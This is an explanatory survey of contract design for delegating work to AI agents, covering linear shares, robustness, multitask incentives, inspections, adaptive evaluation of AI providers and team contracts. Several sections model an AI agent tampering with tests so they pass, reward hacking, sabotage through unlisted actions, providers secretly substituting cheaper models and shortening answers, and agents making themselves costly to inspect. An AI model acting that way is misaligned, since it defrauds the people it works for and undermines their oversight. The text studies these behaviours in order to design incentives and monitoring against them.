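Once a job has three or more possible outcomes, a share of the reward may no longer be the best contract. In the earlier example with a partial repair worth 1 and a lasting repair worth 7, a share of 1/4 gets the agent to write a quick patch and leaves the firm with 3/4 × 4 = 3. A share of 1/2 gets it to trace the cause and also leaves the firm with 1/2 × 6 = 3. No share does better, as Dütting and colleagues note in their 2026 survey, but a bonus of 3 for a lasting repair earns the firm 3.5. The bonus costs less because the firm pays nothing for partial repairs, which are three times as likely after a quick patch as after a search for the cause.

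### How much a single share can lose

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* shows how large this loss can get. Suppose an agent has three options, with expected rewards of 1, 100 and 10,000 and costs of 0, 98.01 and 9,997.02. The firm has to offer a share of 0.99 to get the second option and 0.9999 to get the third, so it earns 1 whichever option it pays for. The third option has a welfare of 2.98, and the firm can earn nearly all of that with a contract that sets a separate payment for each outcome, if the outcomes reveal enough about what the agent did. With n options, the same pattern lets the best such contract earn almost n times as much as the best share, and the ratio can never exceed n. The ratio is large only when there are many options and both rewards and costs vary enormously.

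In a combinatorial job every set of steps is an option, so this bound is useless. Deng and colleagues show that, with n steps and subadditive rewards, the best share earns the firm at least 1/n of the maximum welfare. No contract can earn the firm more than the maximum welfare, because the agent never accepts a loss. This gives a better but still weak bound. With fifty steps, the best single share earns at least a fiftieth of what the best contract would.

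Detailed contracts also have a drawback, which is that the agent can gain by making its results slightly worse, as a salesperson might by cancelling an order. In one example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, the best contract pays the agent 3.93 for an outcome worth 5 to the principal, 2.04 for an outcome worth 5.1 and nothing for an outcome worth 5.2. An agent that receives a share of the outcome's value never gains by reducing that value.

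### When the firm knows only the average rewards

Choosing the bonus of 3 also requires knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose the firm knows each action's cost and expected reward, but not how often each outcome occurs. The quick patch might produce a lasting repair with probability 4/7 and otherwise nothing usable, which still gives an expected reward of 4. The agent's expected bonus for a patch is then 12/7, for a profit of about 0.71, compared with only 0.5 for tracing the cause if that works as before. So the agent writes the patch, and the firm earns 4 − 12/7, or about 2.29. A share of 1/4 or 1/2 would still earn the firm 3, because the agent's expected pay under a share depends only on the expected reward.

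*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proved that this holds in general. If the firm knows only costs and expected rewards, the best share is *max-min optimal*, meaning that no other contract has a higher payoff in its worst case. In 2021, Dütting and colleagues extended the result to agents that choose sets of actions. Their proof is short:

1. Take any contract t. Let R(S) be the expected reward of a set S, and R(A) the expected reward when the agent takes every action.
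2. Imagine that every job ends in one of two ways, worth either R(A) or 0. To give S the right expected reward, the better outcome must have probability R(S)/R(A).
3. The agent's expected pay for S is then t(0) + αR(S), where α = (t(R(A)) − t(0))/R(A). This is a flat fee plus a share.
4. As in the basic two-outcome model, the firm does at least as well with a plain share of α and no fee, or with no payment at all if α is negative.
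5. A share earns the firm the same amount under all probabilities that fit the expected rewards. Its worst case is therefore at least as good as that of t.

*Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) proves a similar result for teams. Dütting and colleagues also observe that their algorithms and hardness results for the best share apply to jobs with many outcomes when f(S) denotes the expected reward.

The theorem applies to a rather narrow case, in which the firm knows the average reward of every set of actions but nothing about the outcomes behind those averages. A firm that learned the averages from past jobs has probably seen the outcomes too, and may be able to use them to design a better contract.

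### Actions that nobody has listed

An AI agent may also be able to do things the firm has never thought of. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studied a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but believes there could be any number of others. The principal judges each contract by its worst case over everything the agent might be able to do.

Paying the agent a share α of the proceeds guarantees the firm a minimum return even when the agent has unlisted options. Let V be the most the agent can earn, after costs, from the options the firm knows about. The agent will choose an unlisted option only if it leaves the agent with at least V after costs. Costs are never negative, so the agent's pay must also be at least V. The firm keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit the agent receives, so it earns at least V(1 − α)/α.

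In the bug fix with three causes, an agent with a share of 1/2 corrects the settings and updates the library, which earns the agent 0.05 and the firm 0.25. The formula guarantees the firm only 0.05. The agent might know an unlisted shortcut that costs nothing, replaces the listed steps and works slightly more than a tenth of the time. With this shortcut, the agent and the firm would each earn slightly more than 0.05.

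To find the share with the best guarantee, the firm calculates (√f(S) − √c(S))² for each known set S, picks the set with the highest value and offers a share of √(c(S)/f(S)). Here that set is again the settings and the library, and the share is √0.4, or about 0.632. A higher share makes the listed steps more profitable for the agent, so a shortcut must succeed more often before the agent prefers it. This share raises the guarantee from 0.05 to 0.068 but lowers the firm's payoff from 0.25 to 0.18 if there is no shortcut.

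Carroll proved that no other kind of contract gives a better guarantee. His proof uses a graph with expected output on the horizontal axis and the agent's expected pay on the vertical axis. A contract is a curve on this graph, and every option the agent might have is a point in the region that the curve encloses (its convex hull). The agent accepts only points at height V or above. The worst of these for the firm is usually the point Q, where the horizontal line at V meets the left edge of the region.

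The straight line that touches the region at Q defines a new contract. It pays at least as much as the old contract for every outcome, so the agent is guaranteed at least as much as before. Along this line, the firm's profit rises with the agent's pay, so the firm's guarantee does not fall either. If the new contract includes a fixed payment, the firm can drop it without changing the agent's choice, leaving a contract that pays the agent only a share.

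The result also holds if there is at most one unlisted option, or if the firm knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output. Offering the agent a menu of contracts does not help the firm, but Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that choosing a share at random does. Carroll had already shown that no single set of unlisted options is the worst for every contract, so a firm can randomise over shares in such a way that no one set is the worst for all of them.

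### When an unlisted action can do damage

Carroll warned that the model does not suit jobs in which the agent could gain a great deal from misbehaving, for example by stealing the output. The model also assumes that no action can severely harm the principal, since the worst possible outcome is an output of zero. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), objects that we should not rule out harmful actions, such as corporate sabotage, when the agent is an AI system.

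In the bug-fix example, at a share of 0.632, the worst possible shortcut works about 18% of the time. If it also damages the firm's systems whenever it fails, the firm loses its guarantee once the damage exceeds 0.083, a twelfth of the value of a fixed bug. Limited liability protects the agent from fines, so it has no reason to avoid the damage, even if it intends no harm.

The firm could give the agent a reason to avoid damage by paying it whenever none occurs, but it would then have to pay on every harmless job. Carroll's formula can be adjusted for a worst outcome of −L by measuring output from −L instead of zero. No contract without randomisation can then guarantee a profit on this job if L is more than 0.1125. An agent that can delete a customer database could easily do more damage than that.

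One open problem on AISI's list is finding the best mechanism when making harm less likely also makes the AI model less useful. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, plan to study a related question by using mechanism design to balance capability and safety. Their grant is among the first 60 announced in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

### Paying for a partial measure

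Both robustness results assume that the firm pays for the reward it actually receives. In practice it often pays for a measurement, such as whether the tests pass. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that strong incentives for what the principal can measure may draw effort away from what it can't. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, because standardised tests measure only basic skills.

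Suppose a risk-neutral agent divides its effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and does some of the unmeasured task even without pay for it. The best rate of pay for measured effort is then

α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms are second derivatives of the agent's cost, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If an extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the unmeasured one, and an hour is equally valuable on either, the agent should receive half the value of its measured work. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative, and the agent should receive more than the full value.

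In the extreme case, the best contract has no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home remodelling job, where the owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful. The contractor finds effort equally hard on either task, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all its effort into speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed wage. A fixed wage works here only because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus, whereas the agent in the combinatorial model would take a flat fee and do nothing.

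### An agent that tampers with the tests

An agent may also raise its measured performance without doing any of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

This example of such tampering uses invented numbers. As before, correcting the settings fixes the bug with probability 0.3 and updating the library fixes it with probability 0.2, at a cost of 0.1 each. The agent can no longer rewrite the module, but it can edit the tests at a cost of 0.16 so that they miss most of the module's faults. Editing the tests raises the chance that they pass by 0.4 but doesn't change the chance that the bug is fixed. The firm pays the agent a share of the value of a fixed bug whenever the tests pass.

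| Agent's share | What the agent does | Chance that the tests pass | Chance that the bug is gone | Payoff the firm expects | Payoff the firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Corrects the settings | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2/5 | Also tampers with the tests | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 1/2 | Also updates the library | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A firm that trusts the tests offers 1/2 and expects to earn 0.45. But it pays the agent 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for work worth 0.5, so it keeps only 0.05. The best share is 1/3, which earns the firm 0.20. If the agent couldn't tamper, the firm could offer 1/2 and keep 0.25. But any share that gets the agent to update the library also gets it to tamper, because tampering costs it less per unit of measured success than the update does.

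Carroll's guarantee fails here because it depends on the firm paying the agent only when the firm benefits. A firm that offered the supposedly safe share of 0.632 would pay 0.57 for work worth 0.5, losing 0.07 on the average job.

In this example the agent still does the real work that is worth its cost. If tampering still cost 0.16 but made the tests pass whatever the fault was, real work would add nothing to the agent's pay. The agent would tamper at any share above 0.16 and fix nothing, so the firm would do best to offer nothing, much as in the remodelling example.

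*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives an early example from AI. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score well by circling around targets without ever finishing the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) explains it with the multitask model, on the grounds that the structure of the measure is unusually transparent in AI. Whether a reward in training works like a payment is a separate question.

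### Better measures and weaker incentives

Lowering the share to 1/3 stops the tampering but also gives up the library update. The firm could instead improve the measure, and the improvement doesn't have to be perfect. If tampering cost the agent more than 0.2, or added less than 0.32 to the chance of passing, the agent would not tamper at a share of 1/2, and the firm would earn 0.25 again. The firm should be willing to spend up to 0.05 per job on improvements such as tests that are harder to game or closer inspection of the work.

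Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that restrictions can substitute for incentives when performance is hard to measure. A firm could remove an action by denying the agent permission to edit the tests. In their model of job design, the principal gives the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. By the same logic, the firm could have one agent write the patch and another, whose pay does not depend on the result, write the tests.

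### Contracts that cannot cover everything

A firm can take these precautions only against problems it has thought of. Economists call a contract *complete* if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every situation. They generally regard such contracts as impossible to write, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same obstacles when they choose a reward function, and that mistakes in it are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

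They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nobody included vases in the reward. A human mover's contract wouldn't mention the vase either, but the mover would walk around it, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Law and custom fill the gaps in the contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to draw on similar outside sources of norms.

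They argue that a general rule such as "minimise your impact" would not be enough, because the right choice depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, for example, people might not care about the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield still recommend better measures and weaker incentives. They suggest rewarding a system for broader results as well as its own task. For example, a system that tags photographs on a social network could also be rewarded for the size of the network and penalised for bad publicity. Offensive tags would then have lowered its reward even if nobody had thought to forbid them. They also suggest rewarding a self-driving car less strongly for speed, so that weaker and less reliable rewards for cooperating with other drivers still affect its behaviour.

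Broader measures can help against problems nobody foresaw. Choosing how far to weaken an incentive is harder, because it requires some idea of what the measure misses. In the tampering example, a firm that relies on its tests sees a payoff of 0.45 at a share of 1/2 and 0.20 at a share of 1/3, so it has no reason, from its tests alone, to choose the lower share.

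## Acting step by step and inspecting the work

In the combinatorial model, the agent commits to a set of actions before it learns whether any of them worked. But an AI agent fixing a bug usually tries something, runs the tests, and tries something else only if the bug is still there. The model also assumes that the firm can check only the final result. In practice, a firm can pay to read the agent's logs or run more tests.

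### Trying one thing at a time

In *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024), the firm announces a contract, and the agent then takes one action at a time. The agent bears the cost of each action and sees its result before deciding whether to stop or try another. When it stops, it hands over its best result so far. The firm sees that result but not the other attempts. Recruiters work this way when they interview several candidates for one job.

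Suppose the agent can write two patches, each of which costs 0.1 and works with probability 0.5, independently of the other. If the agent must decide in advance how many to write, it needs a share of at least 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to write one. It needs at least 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 to write both, because the second patch adds only 0.25 to the chance of success. The firm expects to keep 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 if it offers 0.2 and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 if it offers 0.4, so it offers 0.4.

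If the agent can test the first patch before writing the second, it writes the second only when the first has failed. A share of 0.2 is then enough to cover the cost of the second patch, so the firm offers 0.2 and keeps 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Of the 0.15 the firm gains, 0.05 comes from the agent no longer writing unneeded second patches, and 0.10 comes from the agent's profit, which falls to zero.

The agent faces a puzzle known as *Pandora's box*, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A searcher pays to open boxes one by one and keeps the best prize found. Each box has a *reservation value* z, defined by

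E[max(V − z, 0)] = c,

where V is the unknown prize and c is the cost of opening the box. A searcher who already holds a prize of z is indifferent between stopping and opening this box. The best strategy is to open the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and to stop once the best prize so far exceeds the next reservation value.

For the agent, the prize is its payment for an action's result. If an action succeeds with probability p and the share is α, then p(α − z) = c, so z = α − c/p. The agent therefore starts with the action that has the lowest ratio of cost to success probability, c/p, and stops at the first success. It never tries an action whose ratio is above its share. With n independent actions, there are at most n breakpoints.

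With m possible outcomes, each reservation value is a piecewise linear function of the share, with at most m segments. The agent's strategy changes only where two reservation values cross or where one crosses the payment for an outcome. This gives on the order of n²m breakpoints, so they can be listed in polynomial time. Ezra and colleagues can also compute the best contract with a separate payment for each outcome when the number of outcomes is fixed. Even with three outcomes, such a contract can earn the firm on the order of n times as much as the best share.

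### When one failure is informative

The steps of a bug fix are rarely independent, because a failed attempt tells the agent something about the cause. In the earlier example with exactly one of three possible causes, the firm's best share was 1/2, which earned it 0.25, and the agent never rewrote the module. If the agent can test after each step, it behaves like this:

| Share | What the agent does | Chance of success | Expected cost | Firm's payoff |
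|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Corrects the settings | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | If the bug remains, also updates the library | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.325 |
| 0.40 | If the bug still remains, also rewrites the module | 1 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Once the first two steps have failed, the fault must be in the module, so the rewrite is certain to work and the agent will do it for 0.4. The firm pays a smaller share than before and always gets its bug fixed.

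Three steps are easy to work through, but the problem is hard in general when actions depend on one another. Ezra and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the firm's best payoff, even if the only outcomes are success and failure. The chance that at least one of several dependent actions works is a coverage function, and every coverage function with values between 0 and 1 can arise this way. The proof can therefore use the same hard problem as the earlier result for coverage functions.

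The firm can earn even more if it sees which step produced the result. *Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2024) studies searches such as a buyer's use of an estate agent to find a house. It shows that if the agent cares only about its pay, and the principal can base the payment on where the result came from, the principal earns as much as if it did the searching itself at the same cost. In the bug fix, the firm would pay 1/3 if correcting the settings worked, 0.35 for the library and 0.40 for the rewrite. The agent would break even at every step, and the firm would keep the entire welfare of 0.63. The paper's proof assumes independent results, but these payments work here too. A patch often shows what it changed, so a software firm might be able to pay this way, though the agent would then gain by passing off a change of settings as a rewrite.

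Some jobs call for more than one result. In *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids*, Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing (2026) let the agent hand over any set of results that satisfies a given constraint. The best share is easy to compute if the constraint is a limit on the number of results, or a system of nested limits. With other constraints, the agent's strategy is still easy to find, but the firm's expected earnings from it may be hard to calculate. In one case, calculating them is as hard as finding the probability that two points in an unreliable network stay connected.

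### Checking what the agent did

A firm may also inspect the work before it is finished. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (2026) studies contracts that pay the agent for reaching a certain stage or end the job there. The agent plans backwards, working out its best final action at each stage and using that to choose its first action.

The firm can also inspect the agent's actions themselves. In *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024), the firm names the action it wants, promises a share, and announces how often it will inspect. It pays for every success unless an inspection shows that the agent did something else.

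Their example has three actions, which we can again read as a bug fix. The agent can do nothing, and the bug goes away by itself one time in ten. A quick patch costs 0.1 and works half the time. A full repair costs 0.35 and always works. Without inspection, the firm has to offer a share of 0.5 to get the full repair, and keeps 0.5. Suppose it can check for 0.1 whether the agent made the full repair:

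- If it checks every job, it can lower the share to 0.35 and keep 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55.
- If it checks one job in three, it has to offer 0.375, but it keeps about 0.592.

The paper gives a slightly higher payoff for random checks, 0.607, at a share of 0.35. But the agent makes no profit from the repair at that share, so it would do nothing and rely on the chance that the bug goes away on its own.

If the firm always inspects the same things, the best scheme is easy to compute as long as adding inspections never lowers the total cost. The firm can earn on the order of n times as much by inspecting at random. The best random scheme is easy to compute when inspection costs are submodular, as they may be for monitoring software that tracks several activities at once. With XOS costs, finding it takes exponentially many queries. The agent in this model picks one action from a list, so for a combinatorial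 job the list would have to include every set of steps. Feldman names inspection in combinatorial settings as an open direction.

Inspection matters most when bad work rarely causes harm. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) gives the agent a second choice, whether to follow a safety procedure at extra cost. Skipping the procedure occasionally causes a disaster, and the agent then gets no pay. Without inspection, no share of the reward is large enough to make the agent comply if the probability that skipping causes a disaster is below the procedure's cost divided by the largest expected reward. For example, if the procedure costs 0.01 and a fixed bug is worth 1, pay alone cannot make the agent comply when skipping causes a disaster less than 1% of the time.

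The firm can solve this problem with an inspection that reveals only whether the agent complied. Suppose skipping the procedure leads to disaster one time in a thousand, and the agent earns 0.5 for a repair it is sure to complete. Skipping saves the agent 2% of its pay, so the firm can deter skipping by inspecting just under 2% of jobs.

When inspections become more expensive, the firm inspects less often and pays the agent more. When the safety procedure becomes more expensive, the agent's pay also rises, but the best rate of inspection can rise or fall. Fallah and Jordan also considered a firm with many agents and few inspectors. In their case study, the agents differed only in how much it cost to inspect them, and the firm stopped inspecting a large fraction of the expensive ones. An agent can therefore gain by making itself more expensive to inspect, which gives an AI company a reason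 to keep its system's logs private.

### Looking more closely at the result

A customer usually cannot inspect an AI company's actions. The company may run a cheaper model than the customer expects, and the customer can seldom prove this from the answers alone. But the customer can evaluate the answers more carefully. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) designs contracts for this situation.

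The agent is a provider whose possible actions are the models it could run. The customer first receives a rough signal for free, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a better evaluation. An *adaptive contract* states in advance which signals will lead to this evaluation, what the provider earns for each signal that does not, and what it earns for each combination of signal and evaluation result.

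The cost of evaluation can use up the customer's entire gain from delegating. Suppose a good model costs the provider 1 and produces work worth 2, while a bad model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. If the customer needs an evaluation costing 1 to tell them apart, it spends 1 on the provider and 1 on the evaluation, which is all the work is worth. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a customer that verifies every result at a fixed cost. This cost doesn't change the best share to offer the provider, but the customer may be better off not offering a contract.

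Once the customer has decided which signals to follow up, a linear programme gives the best payments. The difficulty is in choosing the signals, since ten signals can be combined in 1,024 ways. Saig and colleagues found two cases that are easy, both of which assume that a better score is relatively more likely to come from a costlier model:

- **Few models.** If the number of models is fixed, some best contract follows up no more signals than there are models.
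- **Independent evaluations.** If the second evaluation is independent of the first for any given model, as when the customer tests a fresh random sample of the work, the best contract for the costliest model pays for only one combination of signal and evaluation.

Outside these cases, guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard. The proof represents each signal as a point in a network and each way of cheating as a link between two points. Following up a signal exposes the ways of cheating linked to it, so the customer has to follow up at least one signal on every link. The customer's payoff is roughly proportional to the number of signals it can leave out, which is hard even to approximate.

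### Why random inspection needs a limit

Checking only a random fraction of the work saves the customer money, and in this model the customer can always save more by checking less. Suppose it halves the probability of inspection and doubles what it pays after one, with a small adjustment to the payment for uninspected work. The provider's expected pay is the same as before for every model it might run, so it chooses the same model, but the customer spends half as much on inspections.

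The customer can repeat this as often as it likes, and the cost of inspection approaches zero without reaching it. Every contract that involves paying for inspection can therefore be improved, and there may be no best contract, in which case the game has no equilibrium. Contracts near the limit promise enormous payments that the customer almost never has to make. Few customers could afford those payments, and any provider that dislikes risk would refuse the contract. Ezra, Leonardi and Russo had noticed the same trick, and avoided it by letting inspections reduce pay but never increase it.

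Saig and colleagues proved that a best contract exists under either of two restrictions. Under the first, the customer may not promise to pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. Under the second, the customer cannot commit to a rate of inspection, so the provider believes that inspections will be random only if the customer would be equally happy to inspect or not.

Random inspection still helps under these restrictions, but only slightly in the paper's example. Always inspecting after one of the two signals costs the customer 6.6 in payments and inspections. Inspecting 62.5% of the time under the first restriction costs 6.375, and inspecting 52.5% of the time under the second costs 6.315. With unlimited payments, the customer could bring the cost as close to 6 as it liked.

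### Paying for better answers

Saig and colleagues tested adaptive contracts on published benchmark data. In the first experiment, a user asks questions without seeing which of three OpenAI models answers them. The free signal is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. For $0.30, a person compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and an answer that wins is worth $2 to the user. The data cover 805 prompts.

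| Model | Provider's cost per answer | Short answers | Short answers that win | Long answers that win | Average value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.0003 | 21% | 22% | 5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.0003 | 10% | 39% | 44% | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0047 | 11% | 46% | 55% | $1.08 |

GPT-4o is worth $0.20 more per answer than GPT-4o mini, so comparing every answer at $0.30 each would cost more than it gains. Under the best adaptive contract, the user therefore checks only the short answers, about one in nine. The user pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins its comparison and $0.03 for any long answer, which is just enough to make GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice. On average, the user spends about $0.03 per answer on comparisons and $0.05 on payments, and keeps $1.00. That is 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract, where payment depends only on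 length and the provider uses GPT-4o mini. The provider also gains, since its average pay is more than ten times the cost of running GPT-4o.

This experiment calculates what a profit-maximising provider would do, but no provider was offered the contract. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) nevertheless cites it as a demonstration that such contracts can get AI systems to send tasks to the best models. The experiment's three models date from 2023 and 2024, so they were already old when it was published. The method would work with newer models, but the 14% depends on these models, their prices and the prompts. In 100 random resamplings of the prompts, the adaptive contract did strictly better about 90% of the time, with gains mostly between 1.5% and 21%.

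The contract also gives the provider a reason to shorten its answers. A short answer earns more than a long one if it has at least a 7% chance of winning, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo's short answers won 22% of the time. The user would pay another $0.30 to check each shortened answer. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could manipulate the length of its answers.

### Paying for working code

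The second experiment uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and six newer OpenAI models. The customer runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. Saig and colleagues treat the tests as independent and assume the customer always wants GPT-5, which resolves 65% of the 500 bugs at a reported cost of 140. The provider is most tempted to use GPT-5 mini instead, which resolves 59.8% at a cost of 18.

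When tests are cheap, the eight extra tests are run under the best contract if the first two pass. At higher costs, they are run only if the first two fail, and at still higher costs they are never run. When each test costs 125, the best design found in the experiment has 3 initial tests and 17 further ones.

At the published success rates, GPT-5 mini does almost as well as GPT-5 when there are only two tests, so the customer has to pay about 797 on average to make GPT-5 the better choice. Adding eight more tests after two passes lowers the average payment to about 217. But the customer then pays only if all ten tests pass, which happens about once in 74 jobs with GPT-5, so each payment has to be about 16,000.

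The contract in which the customer follows up failures with more tests is even stranger. It pays the provider about 97,000 if the first two tests fail and the next eight all pass, and otherwise nothing. Two initial failures are uncommon, so the customer rarely has to pay for more tests. It is hard to imagine anyone signing this contract, but the restrictions that rule out extreme payments under random inspection do not exclude it, because it involves no random inspection.

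A customer of a continuing service can collect evidence over many answers instead of making a large payment depend on a few tests. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) proposes a running audit that works like a series of bets against the provider's quality. The audit begins with a stake of 1, which changes with each quality score, and the provider loses its fixed payment if the stake is above a set limit when the contract ends. With a limit of 20, a provider that keeps to the promised quality has at most a 5% chance of losing its payment, no matter when the customer ends the contract. The customer needs only the scores and the promised quality, not the success rates of every model the provider might secretly use.

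## Contracts for teams of agents

Instead of giving a whole project to one agent, a firm can split it among several, each with its own costs and pay. If the firm sees only whether the project succeeded, it pays each agent a share of every success, even when that agent contributed nothing. Each agent therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, which economists call *free riding*.

### The least payment that keeps an agent working

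*Multi-Agent Contracts* studies the simplest version, in which each agent i either works, at a cost of cᵢ, or does nothing. If the agents in a set S work, the chance of success is now f(S), and the firm promises each agent i a share αᵢ of the reward.

The model looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. If the agents in S work, agent i expects αᵢf(S) − cᵢ from working with them and αᵢf(S ∖ {i}) from idling while they work. It keeps working only if

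αᵢ ≥ cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S ∖ {i})).

The least sufficient share is thus the agent's cost divided by its marginal contribution to the team. The firm pays exactly this to each member of S and nothing to anyone else, so its payoff is

g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ / f(i | S ∖ {i})) · f(S),

where the sum runs over the agents in S. The firm can get any team to work this way, as long as every member with a cost contributes something. The problem is to pick the right team.

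Suppose two agents can each write a patch at a cost of 0.25. One patch fixes the bug with probability 0.5, and two patches do so with probability 0.75. An agent working alone needs a share of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which leaves the firm with an expected 0.25 of the reward. If both work, each adds 0.25 to the chance of success, so each needs a share of 1. The firm would then pay out twice the reward, so it hires one agent.

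In that example the second patch adds no more than it costs, so nothing is lost. When each patch costs 0.1, the second is worth writing. The firm in the earlier example kept 0.45 by paying a single agent a share of 0.4 to write both. Two separate agents would each need a share of 0.4, which would leave the firm with 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The firm does better by hiring just one of them for a share of 0.2 and keeping 0.40, so nobody writes the second patch.

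The loss can be much larger. In an example from *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, each of n agents can add 1/n to the chance of success at a cost of 1/(2n). Each agent needs half the reward to act, so the firm can profit from hiring only one. With ten agents, the firm keeps 0.05 of a possible welfare of 0.5. If a single agent controlled all ten actions, it would take them all for half the reward, and the firm would keep the full 0.5.

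The firm could also avoid the loss by measuring each agent's part separately. If each agent delivers a tenth of the project and the firm can check each part, it can pay each agent half the value of the part it delivers and again keep 0.5. Without such checks, free riding is a problem because the firm has to base all ten payments on one result.

When the agents' work is complementary, the firm loses less to free riding, but the agents may fail to coordinate. Suppose a fix needs both a patch and a database migration, and a different agent does each at a cost of 0.1. The project fails if either agent idles, so a share of 0.1 each is enough, and the firm keeps 0.8, as it would if a single agent did both. But if each agent expects the other to idle, neither has a reason to work. Paying more for success can't remove this second equilibrium, because neither agent can succeed alone.

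### Choosing the team

Finding the best contract for a team is NP-hard even with additive rewards, the easiest case for a single agent. Feldman outlines a proof based on *partition*, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly half the total.

To see the connection, suppose the agents' contributions add up to 1 and each agent's cost is the square of its contribution. An agent's share then equals its contribution, and a team that contributes x in total leaves the firm with (1 − x)x. The maximum is 0.25, reached only when x is 0.5. The firm can reach it if the contributions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but if they are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the best it can do is 0.24.

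As the example suggests, a nearly best team is easy to find. The approximation scheme rounds each contribution down to a multiple of a small unit and finds the cheapest team for each possible total. With fifty agents and a tolerance of 10%, it considers about 25,000 totals for each guess of the largest contribution in the best team.

When the agents' work overlaps, each agent's share depends on who else is on the team, and this method fails. The algorithm in *Multi-Agent Contracts* instead looks for a team in which no agent costs too much relative to what it adds. Write mᵢ for agent i's marginal contribution, so that its share is cᵢ/mᵢ. With submodular or XOS rewards, the marginal contributions add up to at most f(S). If each share is at most mᵢ/(2f(S)), the shares therefore add up to at most one half. Rearranging that condition gives mᵢ ≥ √(2cᵢf(S)), which is why the algorithm sets its prices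 by the square roots of the costs:

1. Guess Y, the best team's chance of success. A modest number of guesses is enough.
2. Set a price of ½√(cᵢY) for each agent and make a demand query. These prices are only a tool for choosing the team, and the firm never pays them.
3. The best team's prices add up to at most Y/2. The query therefore returns a team with a chance of success of at least Y/2, in which every member contributes at least its price.
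4. Remove agents until the chance of success is at most Y/32. The remaining agents now contribute enough to meet the square-root condition, so the firm keeps at least half of the reward.

The bound in step 3 comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each cost is a share times a marginal contribution. In the best team, the shares add up to at most 1 and the marginal contributions to at most Y, so the square roots of the costs add up to at most √Y.

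Step 4 is simple with submodular rewards, because removing an agent never lowers what the others contribute. With XOS rewards, removing an agent can lower the others' contributions, so the algorithm always removes the agent whose contribution has fallen most relative to its original level. The argument also works only if every agent is small compared with the project, so the algorithm tries each agent alone too and keeps the best result.

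The original proof guarantees 1/258 of the best payoff. In *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026) raised this to 1/3.287 (about 30%) for submodular rewards by guessing the best team's total payment as well as its reward. With value queries alone, they raised the guarantee from 1/642.7 to 1/6.128 (about 16%).

No fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum for all submodular rewards. The proof uses a project with a hidden group of good agents, a fifth of the total, whose work is no more valuable than anyone else's. They are cheaper to hire as a group because removing one of them reduces the reward slightly more. Demand queries don't help find the group, because they select teams by value rather than by marginal contributions. In a large project of this kind, the firm keeps about 0.79 with the hidden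 team and at most 0.75 with the teams a fast algorithm can find, so the loss in this example is small.

The shortfall can be far larger with subadditive rewards. With n agents, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 1/√n of the best payoff, even when the rewards are within a constant factor of a submodular function. Slightly raising one secret team's chance of success can greatly increase each member's marginal contribution, which sharply reduces the pay the team needs. Hiring only the best single agent always earns the firm at least 1/n of the best payoff.

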